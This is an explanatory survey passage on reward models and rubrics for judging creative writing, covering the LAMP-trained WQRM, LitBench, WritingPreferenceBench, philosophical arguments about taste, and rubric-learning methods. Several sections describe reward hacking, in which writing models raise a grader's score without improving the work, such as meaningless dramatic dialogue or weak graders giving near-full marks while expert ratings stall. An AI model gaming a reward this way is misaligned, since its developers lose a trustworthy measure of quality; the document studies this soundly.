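Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, who had all worked on the TTCW study, trained their graders on edits. Their data came from LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), the corpus introduced in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). To make realistic assignments for that paper, researchers had GPT-4o turn individual paragraphs from *The New Yorker*, *The New York Times* and an advice column into questions. One question was what a character called Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote answers of about 200 words, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

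Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing edited these drafts. They highlighted each faulty passage, rewrote or deleted it, and assigned the fault to one of seven categories. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest concerned purple prose, vagueness and inconsistent tenses. One writer replaced "her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts" with "unable to sleep". The writers averaged about eight edits per paragraph and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The 2024 paper reports 1,057 edited paragraphs, while the later study reports 1,282 and used 1,000 of them for training.

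The researchers turned these paragraphs into training data in two ways. The pairwise variant takes a draft and its edited version, in both orders, and predicts which is better. The scalar variant takes one paragraph and predicts the writer's score. A third variant combines the two tasks. All three versions of the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) start from ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that encodes text as numbers but doesn't generate text.

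The scalar variant is trained to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and the actual score, instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. Predicting 6 for a paragraph rated 7 gives a loss of 1, regardless of the other version's score. WQRM scores therefore have a fixed scale from 1 to 10, while Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to give its verdicts as text. Since LAMP contained no explanations, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, based on a few examples by professional writers. On the benchmark described below, the explanations raised the pairwise Llama model's score from 57.6% to 67.3% when it learned to write them, and to 70.2% when it only read them during training. Fein and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced accuracy, but they had over 40 times as many training pairs. Explanations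 may be more useful when there are few training examples.

To test these graders, the researchers built the Writing Quality benchmark from five existing collections. Four of the collections include each pair in both orders, so the benchmark's 4,729 judgments cover 3,344 distinct pairs. The table shows pairwise accuracy for the best WQRM (the combined variant) and two general language models acting as judges.

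| Collection | Texts compared | Basis of the label | Judgments | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published prose and AI imitations | Assumed: the author wins | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| TTCW stories | *New Yorker* and AI stories | Expert rankings | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts, edited by AI, by a writer or not at all | Expert rankings | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
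| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and student imitations | Assumed: the author wins | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | Two AI responses | Users' votes | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| **Average** | | | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

Most of the general models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.0% and OpenAI's o1 51.7%, and only o3 did clearly better. Synthetic Mirror lowered GPT-4o's average the most, because GPT-4o preferred the AI imitation to the published original more than 90% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the judges available in late 2026 perform.

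The 74.3% is a plain average of the five collections, so the 144 judgments on the TTCW stories count as much as the 1,959 from LM Arena. Counting every judgment equally would lower it to about 70%. The WQRM's entire lead over o3 comes from Synthetic Mirror and the LAMP test set, and o3 matched or beat it on the other three collections. Those two are also the closest to the WQRM's training task of telling an AI draft from a text that a writer has improved. Even a commercial AI detector averaged 65.0% on the benchmark.

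The source of the labels strongly affects what a grader learns. Fein and colleagues ran their best model, which was trained on Reddit votes, on the same benchmark, and it scored between 47% and 54% on four of the collections. The exception was Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts and the model scored 66.8%, almost the same as the WQRM.

### The study with nine writers

The researchers then tested whether writers would agree with the WQRM on new text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on LAMP to imitate the writers' edits, generated 20 revisions of each draft, and the WQRM scored the drafts and revisions. The researchers discarded revisions that scored below the draft, then grouped each draft with its highest-scoring revision and one chosen at random. Nine professional writers ranked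 these sets, with three writers ranking each set.

On average, the writers ranked the highest-scoring revision 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. They agreed with the WQRM on 66% of the comparisons, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. A three-point gap between Bradley–Terry scores would predict 95%, so WQRM scores shouldn't be interpreted on that scale.

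In one example, a narrator remembers his father's faith in his writing. The draft scored 3.30 and ends by describing the father's belief as "a compass, gently reminding me of where I've been". The best revision, which is much shorter, scored 6.84 and ends with "I swear I can still hear him now." The writers ranked the three versions in the same order as the WQRM did.

The result supports using the WQRM to choose between revisions of the same draft. However, the editing models were trained on the same corpus as the grader, so the revisions mostly differed in ways that LAMP's editors had already marked. The study didn't test whether the WQRM can choose between two stories with different plots.

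### What "edited is better" teaches

The pairwise training labels are based on the assumption that an edited paragraph is always better than its draft. The scores are not an independent check on this, because the writer who edited a paragraph also scored both versions. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* includes a better check, in which writers ranked a raw draft, another writer's edit and a language model's edit without knowing which was which. They ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time. The raw draft or the model's edit came first in the other 35%, so at most about a third of these rankings contradict the assumption.

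A model trained on such labels learns to recognise text that looks edited. Much of what it learns is useful, because the editors removed many clichés. But 18% of their edits were deletions and only 8% were insertions, so the model could also learn that shorter is better. It might then penalise a novelist's deliberately ornate sentence because it resembles one an editor would have cut.

The labels also contain no example of an edit that spoiled a paragraph. In another test, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu started with the original drafts in the LAMP test set and reapplied the writers' edits one at a time. The median WQRM score rose by 0.2 with each edit, which they take as evidence that the model is sensitive to small improvements. A model that had only learned that more editing is better would show the same pattern. Adding deliberately bad edits would help distinguish the two explanations.

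Pairs of this kind can't teach a model much about plot, characters or ideas, because the draft and its edited version usually share them. The scalar scores can teach it a little more, since they also rank different drafts against each other. Neither kind of label covers prose that was good to begin with, and the researchers acknowledge that the WQRM wasn't fully able to reward it. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all with a score of 7.5, which they chose as the midpoint between average and best.

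The retrained model gave excerpts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Language models that wrote from short prompts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. When the prompts supplied detailed content, the newest models in the test, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 7.0, while students reached 8.6. The researchers regard the award-winning authors' high scores as evidence of generalisation, because the test covered 50 excerpts and the model had trained on only five authors. But the new labels had assigned a perfect score to prose by such authors, which partly explains the result. The students' median is harder to explain by the labels, which gave student work only 7.5, though these students were imitating the award-winning authors.

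Other researchers have since used the WQRM as a ready-made measure of quality. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) applied it only to passages of 150 to 400 words, the length of the paragraphs it was trained on. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared its scores with people's judgments of whether a text was slop, meaning low-quality AI writing. The correlation was only 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for a second collection. The scores correlated more closely with the number of faults people had marked in each text, at 0.48 and 0.19. This makes sense, since the model learned from editors who corrected drafts one fault at a time.

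## Whether learned graders detect quality that criteria miss

The editors whose corrections trained the Writing Quality Reward Models assigned every fault to one of seven categories, so they could name what they were correcting. A more ambitious claim is that learned graders can detect qualities nobody knows how to list. The argument has three premises: some artistic qualities don't follow from any list of conditions, people still recognise these qualities with some consistency, and a model fitted to enough of their verdicts can learn to recognise them too. If all three hold, a learned grader can detect qualities in a story that a grader with stated criteria would miss.

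### Whether a list of conditions could be enough

*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) distinguishes two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting has pale colours and curving lines, but it takes taste to see that the painting is delicate. The delicacy depends on the colours and lines, and a critic can point to them when explaining the judgment. But Sibley claims that no description in such neutral terms guarantees delicacy, because a second painting could fit the same description and be insipid.

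Other words do have conditions. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles must be square. "Intelligent" is looser, since no single ability is essential, but a person with enough of the relevant abilities must count as intelligent. Sibley denies that "delicate" has even these looser conditions. He accepts that neutral features can exclude a quality, so a picture consisting of a few pale grey bars can't be garish. If he is right, a program could reject a story for its countable faults but could never use countable features to establish that the story is moving.

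Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that no rule could prove something beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* entry explains that he thought a judgment of taste rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. A reader who feels nothing therefore has no basis for calling a poem beautiful, whatever principles a critic cites.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi observes that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. But he also describes a police method in which witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and so communicate much of what they couldn't put into words. A reader's inability to say why a story works is therefore weak evidence that no one could write the reasons down.

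Monroe Beardsley, another philosopher of art, thought that critics do have general criteria. In *Aesthetics* (1958), he argued that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour, and that other features matter through their effect on these three. A joke that improves one story by adding intensity can be a flaw in another if it breaks the unity. His argument is a good reply to the view that criticism has no principles, but a weaker one to Sibley, who lists "unified" among the words that take taste to apply. Whether a story's elements form a unified whole is one of the two TTCW questions on which the experts agreed least.

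A rubric can thus contain the right criteria and still depend mostly on the taste of whoever applies it. An LLM judge that marks a story for unity relies on a sense of unity learned from examples. Sibley's argument is therefore stronger against word counts and phrase lists than against rubrics. A rubric's criteria may still not cover everything that readers respond to.

### Shared taste and its imitation

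Some evidence supports the second premise. Teresa Amabile's expert readers agreed closely about prose and poetry, and the TTCW experts' totals correlated at 0.69. But people can agree without perceiving the same subtle quality. They may all have noticed the same broken grammar, or learned the same conventions in similar writing courses.

Kant's second condition for a judgment of taste is universality. Someone who calls a poem beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, without predicting that they will. Kant adds that a hundred voices praising a poem won't make a person who doesn't find it beautiful inwardly approve of it. By that standard, a hundred upvotes show what people liked but don't settle whether they were right.

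*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* builds on Sibley's thesis to argue that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable: they share no common scale, even in works that people consider very similar. If so, readers have no rational basis for ranking the wit of the shower story above the horror of the asylum story, which is the kind of ranking a preference pair requires. A grader could still predict the labels, because readers' choices may be regular even if nobody can justify them, but it would be predicting how readers habitually choose.

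The third premise is plausible by analogy, since programs have learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone writing down how. The main objection is that a model can predict verdicts from features that merely accompany the quality. Sibley himself describes a person without taste who observes critics carefully, works out some rules of thumb and often says the right thing. A slight change in the object could make this person wrong, because they don't see what the critics see. A reward model might also rely on accompanying features, and its accuracy on familiar kinds of story wouldn't rule this out.

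*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives examples of reward hacking, which means raising a grader's score without improving the work. Its method added penalties for specific faults during training on creative writing. One penalty, added at step 10, covers dialogue whose lines sound dramatic but contradict each other or mean nothing. Another, added at step 85, covers stories in which a whole invented society serves as a transparent metaphor for one emotional lesson. Both faults imitate depth, so a grader that had learned only the outward signs of depth would reward them.

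### LitBench

LitBench is directly relevant to the third premise because it compares graders trained on readers' choices with LLM judges that were only prompted. Its stories come from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Fein and colleagues first removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes because small counts are noisy. They also removed stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words).

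They then applied three rules to the pairs. The vote counts had to differ by at least 25% of the higher count, so a story with 10 votes could form a pair with one that had 14, but not 13. The story with more votes also had to be the newer one. The third rule balanced the pairs for length, at both small and large differences.

The training set contains stories from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs of later stories, averaging 550 words. Splitting by date makes it less likely that a judge's original training data included the test stories. The table gives pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs.

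| Grader | Trained on LitBench | Writes reasons first | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Yes | No | 78 |
| Generative reward model, letter only | Yes | No | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Yes | 73.1 |
| Generative reward model with reasoning | Yes | Yes | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | 70.2 |
| Linear model on 32 features | Yes | No | 61.2 |
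| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | No | Yes | 58.1 |

Training on votes made a large difference. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 58.1% as an untrained judge, while a reward model of the same size scored 78%. The reward model beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, by about 120 of the 2,480 pairs, too many to put down to chance.

The lead is harder to interpret. The trained graders had learned from tens of thousands of examples of this forum's preferences, whereas Claude had a short prompt. If the forum's users are unusually fond of punchlines, a grader becomes more accurate by learning this, whether or not punchlines make stories better. Fein and colleagues did try several prompts for the judges on 500 training pairs and keep the most accurate. The result therefore shows that the votes contain information that was missing from those prompts. A longer and better-informed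 prompt might have supplied some of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also dates from early 2025, so the gap could be different for a current judge.

Fein and colleagues also tested their scalar model by having it rank new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 64 per prompt. Then 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

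That is a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories, although it isn't directly comparable with the 78%. The 78% is a share of pairs, each with one label that summarises many votes, while the 56.4% is a share of individual choices. The 56.4% could mean that a slim majority of readers agreed with the model on nearly every pair, or that large majorities agreed with it on some pairs and disagreed on others. The model had also learned from stories by hundreds or thousands of people, whereas these 64 were a language model's answers to one prompt and may have differed too little for readers to care. Either way, the study is only modest evidence that the model had learned something general about fiction.

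### Features with names

Fein and colleagues built the linear model in the table to find out what voters prefer. They used an existing model to turn each story into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of stories. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses its input using a few recurring features, on these differences. It had 32 features and used an average of four for each pair. A language model then described each feature after reading examples in which it was strong or absent. The linear model predicted the preferred story from a weighted sum of the features.

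Detailed inner thoughts and emotional reflection by the protagonist had the largest positive weight. Self-referential storytelling, witty or darkly humorous dialogue and warm family relationships also had positive weights. Long passages about the history of an invented world and vivid descriptions of pain or illness had negative weights. First-person narration that stays with the narrator's own perspective had the largest weight in absolute value, at −0.288.

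Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the votes reflect aspects of writing quality. A creative-writing teacher might praise some of them, such as emotional reflection. Others look more like the tastes of a particular audience. A preference for warm families is about subject matter, and many admired stories have a first-person narrator who is present throughout.

The linear model was right on 61.2% of pairs and the best reward model on 78%. Several things more ordinary than unnamed quality could explain the gap of about 17 points. With only about four active features per pair, the linear model used very little information about two stories of several hundred words each. A few hundred features might have closed part of the gap, and each could still have had a plain description. The embedding may also have lost details that matter, such as a clue in the second sentence that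 sets up the last one.

A weighted sum is also a poor way to combine features whose value depends on one another. Suppose readers like a late reveal only if the story has prepared for it. A linear model with one weight for reveals and another for preparation can't express that rule. A reward model can learn it, and its extra accuracy would then come from a rule that anyone could state in one sentence.

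The judges' results support the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was instructed in ordinary language, with no training on the votes, and scored about 12 points above the linear model. It may not have relied on the qualities its explanations mention, but a grader with a written standard can clearly exceed the linear model's 61.2%. That figure also doesn't quite measure how well a written standard performs, because the linear model used the strength of each learned feature and the descriptions came afterwards. A person who graded stories from the descriptions alone might do worse.

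Even if no criterion could describe part of the gap, that part could reflect forum habits too diffuse to name, such as a preference for certain subjects at certain times, rather than quality. To support the argument from taste, researchers would need to show that the extra accuracy remains when the list of criteria is much better, and that it also holds for readers who don't use the forum.

### WritingPreferenceBench

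Removing obvious faults from pairs of answers should leave only subtler differences for a grader to find. *Beyond Correctness* tried to do this in WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Two creative-writing teachers drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to product reviews and meeting minutes. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the task. Annotators rated the remaining answers from 0 to 3, and the researchers used those ratings to form the pairs.

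They tested seven existing reward models, none of them trained on these pairs. The table gives each model's pairwise accuracy.

| Reward model | Kind | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, reasons first | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative, reasons first | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative, reasons first | 50.3 | 56.8 |
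| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 53.5 | 46.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the highest of six results for generative models, and the lowest is 50.3%. The paper describes the scalar models' average as indistinguishable from guessing, but one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, got about 750 of the 1,200 English pairs right. That is far more than guessing would explain, and it matches the 14-billion-parameter generative model's result on those pairs.

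The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are nearly identical, which looks like a copying error and makes the scalar average less certain. Leaving both out raises that average from 52.7% to 54.7%, so the possible error doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of model.

The researchers also stress that each model's accuracy varies a lot by genre, and infer that graders rely on genre-specific tricks. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it contains about 11 pairs. A score of 18.2% would then mean two correct answers, and a few different verdicts would change the score substantially.

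Because annotators worked from a written rubric, even the best result can show only a limited amount about qualities the rubric doesn't list. The rubric has general questions about structure and language, and further questions for each genre. For fiction, annotators considered whether the characters are consistent, whether the writer shows events through action and detail, and whether the story uses devices such as foreshadowing. Beardsley would be comfortable with a grader that reproduced their scores. Sibley could reply that the top score requires writing that is creative and feels natural, and that no condition in the rubric determines whether a text meets that description.

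Judging some of the pairs may not require taste. A score of 1 covers text that is in the wrong language, has a subheading on every paragraph or uses oddly technical vocabulary. The rejected texts in the Chinese pairs had a median score of 1, so many of them probably had such faults. The preferred English texts were also longer, with a mean of 1,450 words against 840 for the rejected ones and a median of 962 against 792. Always choosing the longer text would have been a useful baseline.

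### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

On LitBench, a trained grader's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when it wrote out reasons before its verdict. But *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. Whether reasoning helps matters for the argument from taste, because if readers respond to something that no one can put into words, having to give reasons first might lead a grader to the wrong verdict.

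The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to, because *Beyond Correctness* didn't test a generative reward model that answers without reasoning. Its own test of 14 LLM judges also counts against its conclusion, since the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. The best judge on English text was Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning. It scored 68.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. All these models date from 2025.

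*Rewarding Creativity* has the same gap in its design, because it did not test a generative model that gave only a verdict. On a test set of 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters, its best reasoning model scored 68.3%, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 62.0% and a scalar model of the same size at 54.1%. The study does report scores after each of two training stages. The model scored 63.1% after learning to imitate explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts without constraining the content of the reasoning, then added 5.2 points. Two smaller versions gained 4.9 and 6.3 points at the same stage.

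The reasoning model in LitBench did not have that second stage, and the explanations it imitated could sound convincing without including what decided the vote. Its accuracy rose with model size, reaching 74%, while the letter-only models hardly improved. That trend is consistent with small models handling the reasoning format badly.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, come closest to a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on stories from LitBench, some to answer with a letter alone and others to reason first. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers also compared ways of teaching it to reason:

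| Training of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| Its own reasoning, kept when the verdict was right | 60.7 |
| Imitation of a larger model's reasoning | 64.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 83.2 |

Imitation helped a little and rewarding correct verdicts helped a lot, so the poor result in LitBench may be due more to the training method than to reasoning itself. However, the letter-only models learned by imitating the correct letter, without reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues point out that comparing the two formats therefore also means comparing two training methods.

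The 83.2% can't be compared with LitBench's 78% either, because it measures agreement with another model. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes and used its verdicts as the labels for all the smaller models. That judge agreed with the votes on 79% of the validation pairs. A smaller model that disagrees with the judge on 16.8% of the same pairs could match the votes on anywhere from 62% of them, if the judge was right every time they disagreed, to 96%, if the judge was wrong every time. If the disagreements are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, the figure is about 69%. Reasoning may therefore have improved the smaller models' predictions of the judge's verdicts without improving their predictions of readers' votes.

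In a third 2026 study, Liu and colleagues trained small models to write reviews of stories with scores on the 14 TTCW questions, either directly or after reasoning at length. The direct models completed nearly every review, while the reasoning models completed only 86 to 91%. Most failures were loops, in which a model repeated nearly the same remark hundreds of times and never gave its scores. Nearly all the loops began on three questions that require lists, especially the one about pacing, for which the grader must list the scenes where the story compresses or stretches time.

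In those experiments, the model that reasoned before scoring also agreed less with the teacher's scores, even on the reviews it finished. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 8-billion-parameter model that gave scores directly reached 0.524, and the one that reasoned first reached 0.495 on its finished reviews. The second model had still come to depend on reasoning, since switching it off lowered agreement by 0.042 on the stories it completed both ways. On individual questions, reasoning improved the marks for the balance of scene and summary but worsened those for pacing. Other language models had supplied all the scores used for comparison, so these results don't show which method comes closer to human judgment.

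### The missing comparison

Separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of training method would require at least four graders, all trained from the same base model on the same human-labelled pairs. Two would give only a letter, and two would reason first. In each format, one grader would learn by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. LitBench covers imitation in both formats. Raychev and colleagues trained a letter-only grader by imitation and a reasoning grader by reinforcement learning, but used labels from a model. Neither study includes a letter-only grader trained by reinforcement learning, which would be the proper comparison for the 83.2%.

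A fair test would also equalise computation, since a grader that writes several hundred words uses far more per verdict than one that writes a letter. For instance, the letter-only grader could be a larger model. The researchers should give each grader every pair in both orders, and they should repeat the training several times because a single run can do well by chance.

Some of the pairs would have to come from readers who chose between stories without any criteria, and the rest from readers who followed a rubric. Reasoning might help mainly on the rubric pairs, where a grader can reconstruct the questions the annotators asked themselves. That would explain some of the disagreement between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench, which differ in whether annotators followed a rubric as well as in their models. Reasoning could also plausibly help on both sets once the training was equal.

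The most interesting outcome for the argument from taste would be a letter-only grader that consistently beat an equally well-trained reasoning grader at predicting both the unguided choices and new readers' choices. Researchers could then ask readers what they had noticed in the pairs on which the two graders disagreed. If adding the readers' answers to the reasoning grader's instructions closed the gap, the missing quality was one that people could name when asked.

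## Rubrics derived from human judgments

One way to turn readers' choices into written criteria is to ask the readers what they noticed. A cheaper way is to have a language model guess the criteria, then keep the guesses that reproduce the readers' choices. People can read and dispute the resulting rubric like a hand-written one, but its standard comes from human judgments, as a reward model's does.

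*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version called OpenRubrics. A language model compares a preferred response with a rejected one and writes criteria based on the differences. A filter then removes any rubric that ranks the pair wrongly. The filter only works on pairs whose winner is already known, so to grade responses to a new prompt, a developer needs a model that can write a good rubric before anyone has compared the responses.

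### Training a rubric writer on experts' choices

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained such a model for research reports, the long documents an AI system writes after searching the web. One question was which real cat breed probably inspired the Cheshire Cat and what colours its coat and eyes usually are. The researchers generated several reports for each question and kept the best two, so that few pairs had an obvious winner. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree judged the pairs. At least three of them read each pair and had to choose a winner, and the majority vote became the label, which produced 5,651 labelled pairs.

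During training, the rubric writer receives only the question, not the reports. It drafts eight rubrics, with instructions to include 7 to 20 criteria in each and to weight them from 5 for an essential point down to −2 for a serious error. A larger language model then scores how closely each report matches each criterion, from 1 to 10. A program rescales these scores to a range of 0 to 1 and computes their weighted average, S, using the same formula as Gunjal and colleagues.

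Each draft rubric then earns a reward with three parts:

R = R_pref + R_judge + R_format

R_pref is 1 if the report the experts preferred has the higher S, and −1 otherwise. R_judge is the larger model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how logical, complete and relevant the rubric is. R_format is −1 if software can't parse the rubric and 0 if it can. GRPO then trains the rubric writer on these rewards.

For the twist prompt, suppose one draft rubric gives a weight of 5 to clues that prepare for the ending and 3 to the size of the reversal. If the shower story gets 0.8 and 0.5 on these criteria and the asylum story gets 0.3 and 0.9, their totals are 0.69 and 0.53. The shower story, which readers preferred, scores higher, so R_pref is 1. A second draft rubric with the weights swapped gives totals of 0.61 and 0.68, which puts the asylum story ahead, so R_pref is −1. If the larger model rates both rubrics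 at 3, their rewards are 4 and 2, and the rubric writer learns to put more weight on planted clues for similar prompts.

R_judge has a wider range than R_pref, so a rubric that ranks the wrong report higher can still get a higher reward than a rubric that ranks the reports correctly, if its rating is more than two points higher. Lv and colleagues therefore also trained rubric writers on each signal separately. The table gives pairwise accuracy on about 570 pairs whose questions were not in the training data.

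| Method | GPT-5 (%) | Qwen3-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores each report without a rubric | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| Model compares the two reports without a rubric | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Model writes a rubric when prompted | 60.8 | 58.5 |
| Rubric writer trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | – | 59.6 |
| Rubric writer trained on the larger model's ratings | – | 61.5 |
| Rubric writer trained on experts' choices | – | 64.8 |
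| Rubric writer trained on both | – | 65.7 |

A single hand-written rubric for all questions scored 48.8%, no better than guessing. A fairly small model trained on the experts' choices scored about four points higher than GPT-5's prompted rubrics, which is the best evidence that the method learns something from people. Adding the larger model's ratings raised the score by only 0.9 points, or about five pairs.

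Two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs. Lv and colleagues treat this figure as a practical upper limit on accuracy and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But the labels are majority votes, which vary less than single opinions. Suppose 83% of experts favoured the same report in each pair. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, but a majority of three would choose the favoured report about 92% of the time, so an ideal grader could reach 92%. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if experts always agreed on some pairs and were evenly divided on all the others. The rubrics therefore probably have more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest.

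Guidelines also shaped the experts' choices. When qualities conflicted, the guidelines told them to put fit to the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. The rubric writer may have partly recovered these instructions from their choices. Labels for fiction would probably be noisier, since readers often have no such guidelines. Even in this study, agreement was lower for questions about the arts (a kappa of 0.35) than for those about law (0.50).

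Lv and colleagues used rubrics learned from human labels as the reward for training a report-writing system. The system scored 49.3 on a public benchmark, compared with 43.4 for the same system trained with GPT-5's rubrics. Only a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged these results.

### Mining criteria from the request

Expert comparisons are expensive, so other researchers have looked for cheaper sources of criteria. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from the writing request alone. It collects many candidate criteria and then merges them, much as social scientists build categories from interviews. Because the method uses no human verdicts, it can show how much careful rubric writing achieves without them.

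The language model Qwen3-32B builds each rubric in three steps. It first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that a response to the request should have, at least half of them specific to that request, and explains how a reader could observe each one. It then merges overlapping candidates and drops marginal ones until 5 to 8 remain. Finally, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance for each remaining quality. Each level covers two marks, so the maximum for a quality ranges from 10 to 16.

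During training, Qwen3-32B marks a text on every quality, and the reward is the sum of the marks divided by the sum of the maxima:

r = Σ sₖ / Σ sₖᵐᵃˣ

A text that scores 8 out of 10 for voice, 6 out of 12 for structure and 12 out of 16 for imagery gets 26/38, or 0.68. This formula gives imagery 1.6 times the weight of voice because the model described more levels for it. Merging overlapping criteria prevents double counting, but differences in the number of levels still introduce unintended weights.

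The writing model also receives the rubric before it writes. Zhao and colleagues expanded 6,000 existing prompts into 19,000 and derived a rubric for each. They trained small Qwen models on the best of five sample responses to each of about 15,000 prompts, and used the remaining prompts for reinforcement learning. They also trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics for new requests in a single step.

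On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing tasks, the 4-billion-parameter writer's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the 8-billion-parameter writer's from 0.713 to 0.871. A model trained to grade that benchmark assigned the scores. The three-step procedure seems to matter, because the smaller writer reached only 0.766 when Qwen3-32B wrote each training rubric in a single call.

Some of the improvement may come from the writer having the rubric while it writes. The training comparison can't show how much, because it doesn't include an untrained writer that received a rubric. WritingBench also grades each response by criteria specific to its request, so a rubric mined from that request probably includes some of the same criteria.

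Four human experts also scored the responses without knowing which model had written them. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. However, the experts used the benchmark's own criteria and scale, so their scores don't show which texts they would have preferred without that guidance. The evaluation also doesn't measure whether the mined rubrics rank texts as readers would, because it scores the trained models, not the rubrics.

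### Writing a rubric from critiques

A critique explains what is wrong with a story, so it gives a rubric writer more information than the request alone. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether an expert's critiques could correct a weak grader. They used Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert in place of a person, which let them also train a writing model on the expert's own scores for comparison. That training took on the order of 100,000 gradings.

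The writer and the weak grader were both Qwen3-8B. The writer produced stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words. The expert graded stories by writing a detailed critique of each and then a score out of 100. Training directly on those scores raised the expert's rating of the writer's stories by 39 points, and Ye and Benton report every other method's gain as a share of this one. Training on rewards from the weak grader, which used the same instructions as the expert, achieved only 8% of that gain, or about 3 points, before the expert's ratings began to fall.

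To write a better rubric, a strong language model read 10 stories with critiques from both the expert and the weak grader, so it could see where the weak grader had gone wrong and write guidance to correct it. The researchers generated 20 such rubrics and tested each on 800 other stories by measuring how well the weak grader's scores under that rubric correlated with the expert's among stories on the same topic. They used the best three rubrics together as the reward. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded about 100 new stories, and when the expert's scores had fallen, the researchers collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics.

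The rubrics achieved up to 35% of the possible gain, or about 14 points, with roughly 3,000 expert gradings. Nearly all of this gain came from the first set of rubrics. In later rounds, the weak grader soon gave the writer's stories almost full marks even under new rubrics, while the expert's ratings did not rise much further.

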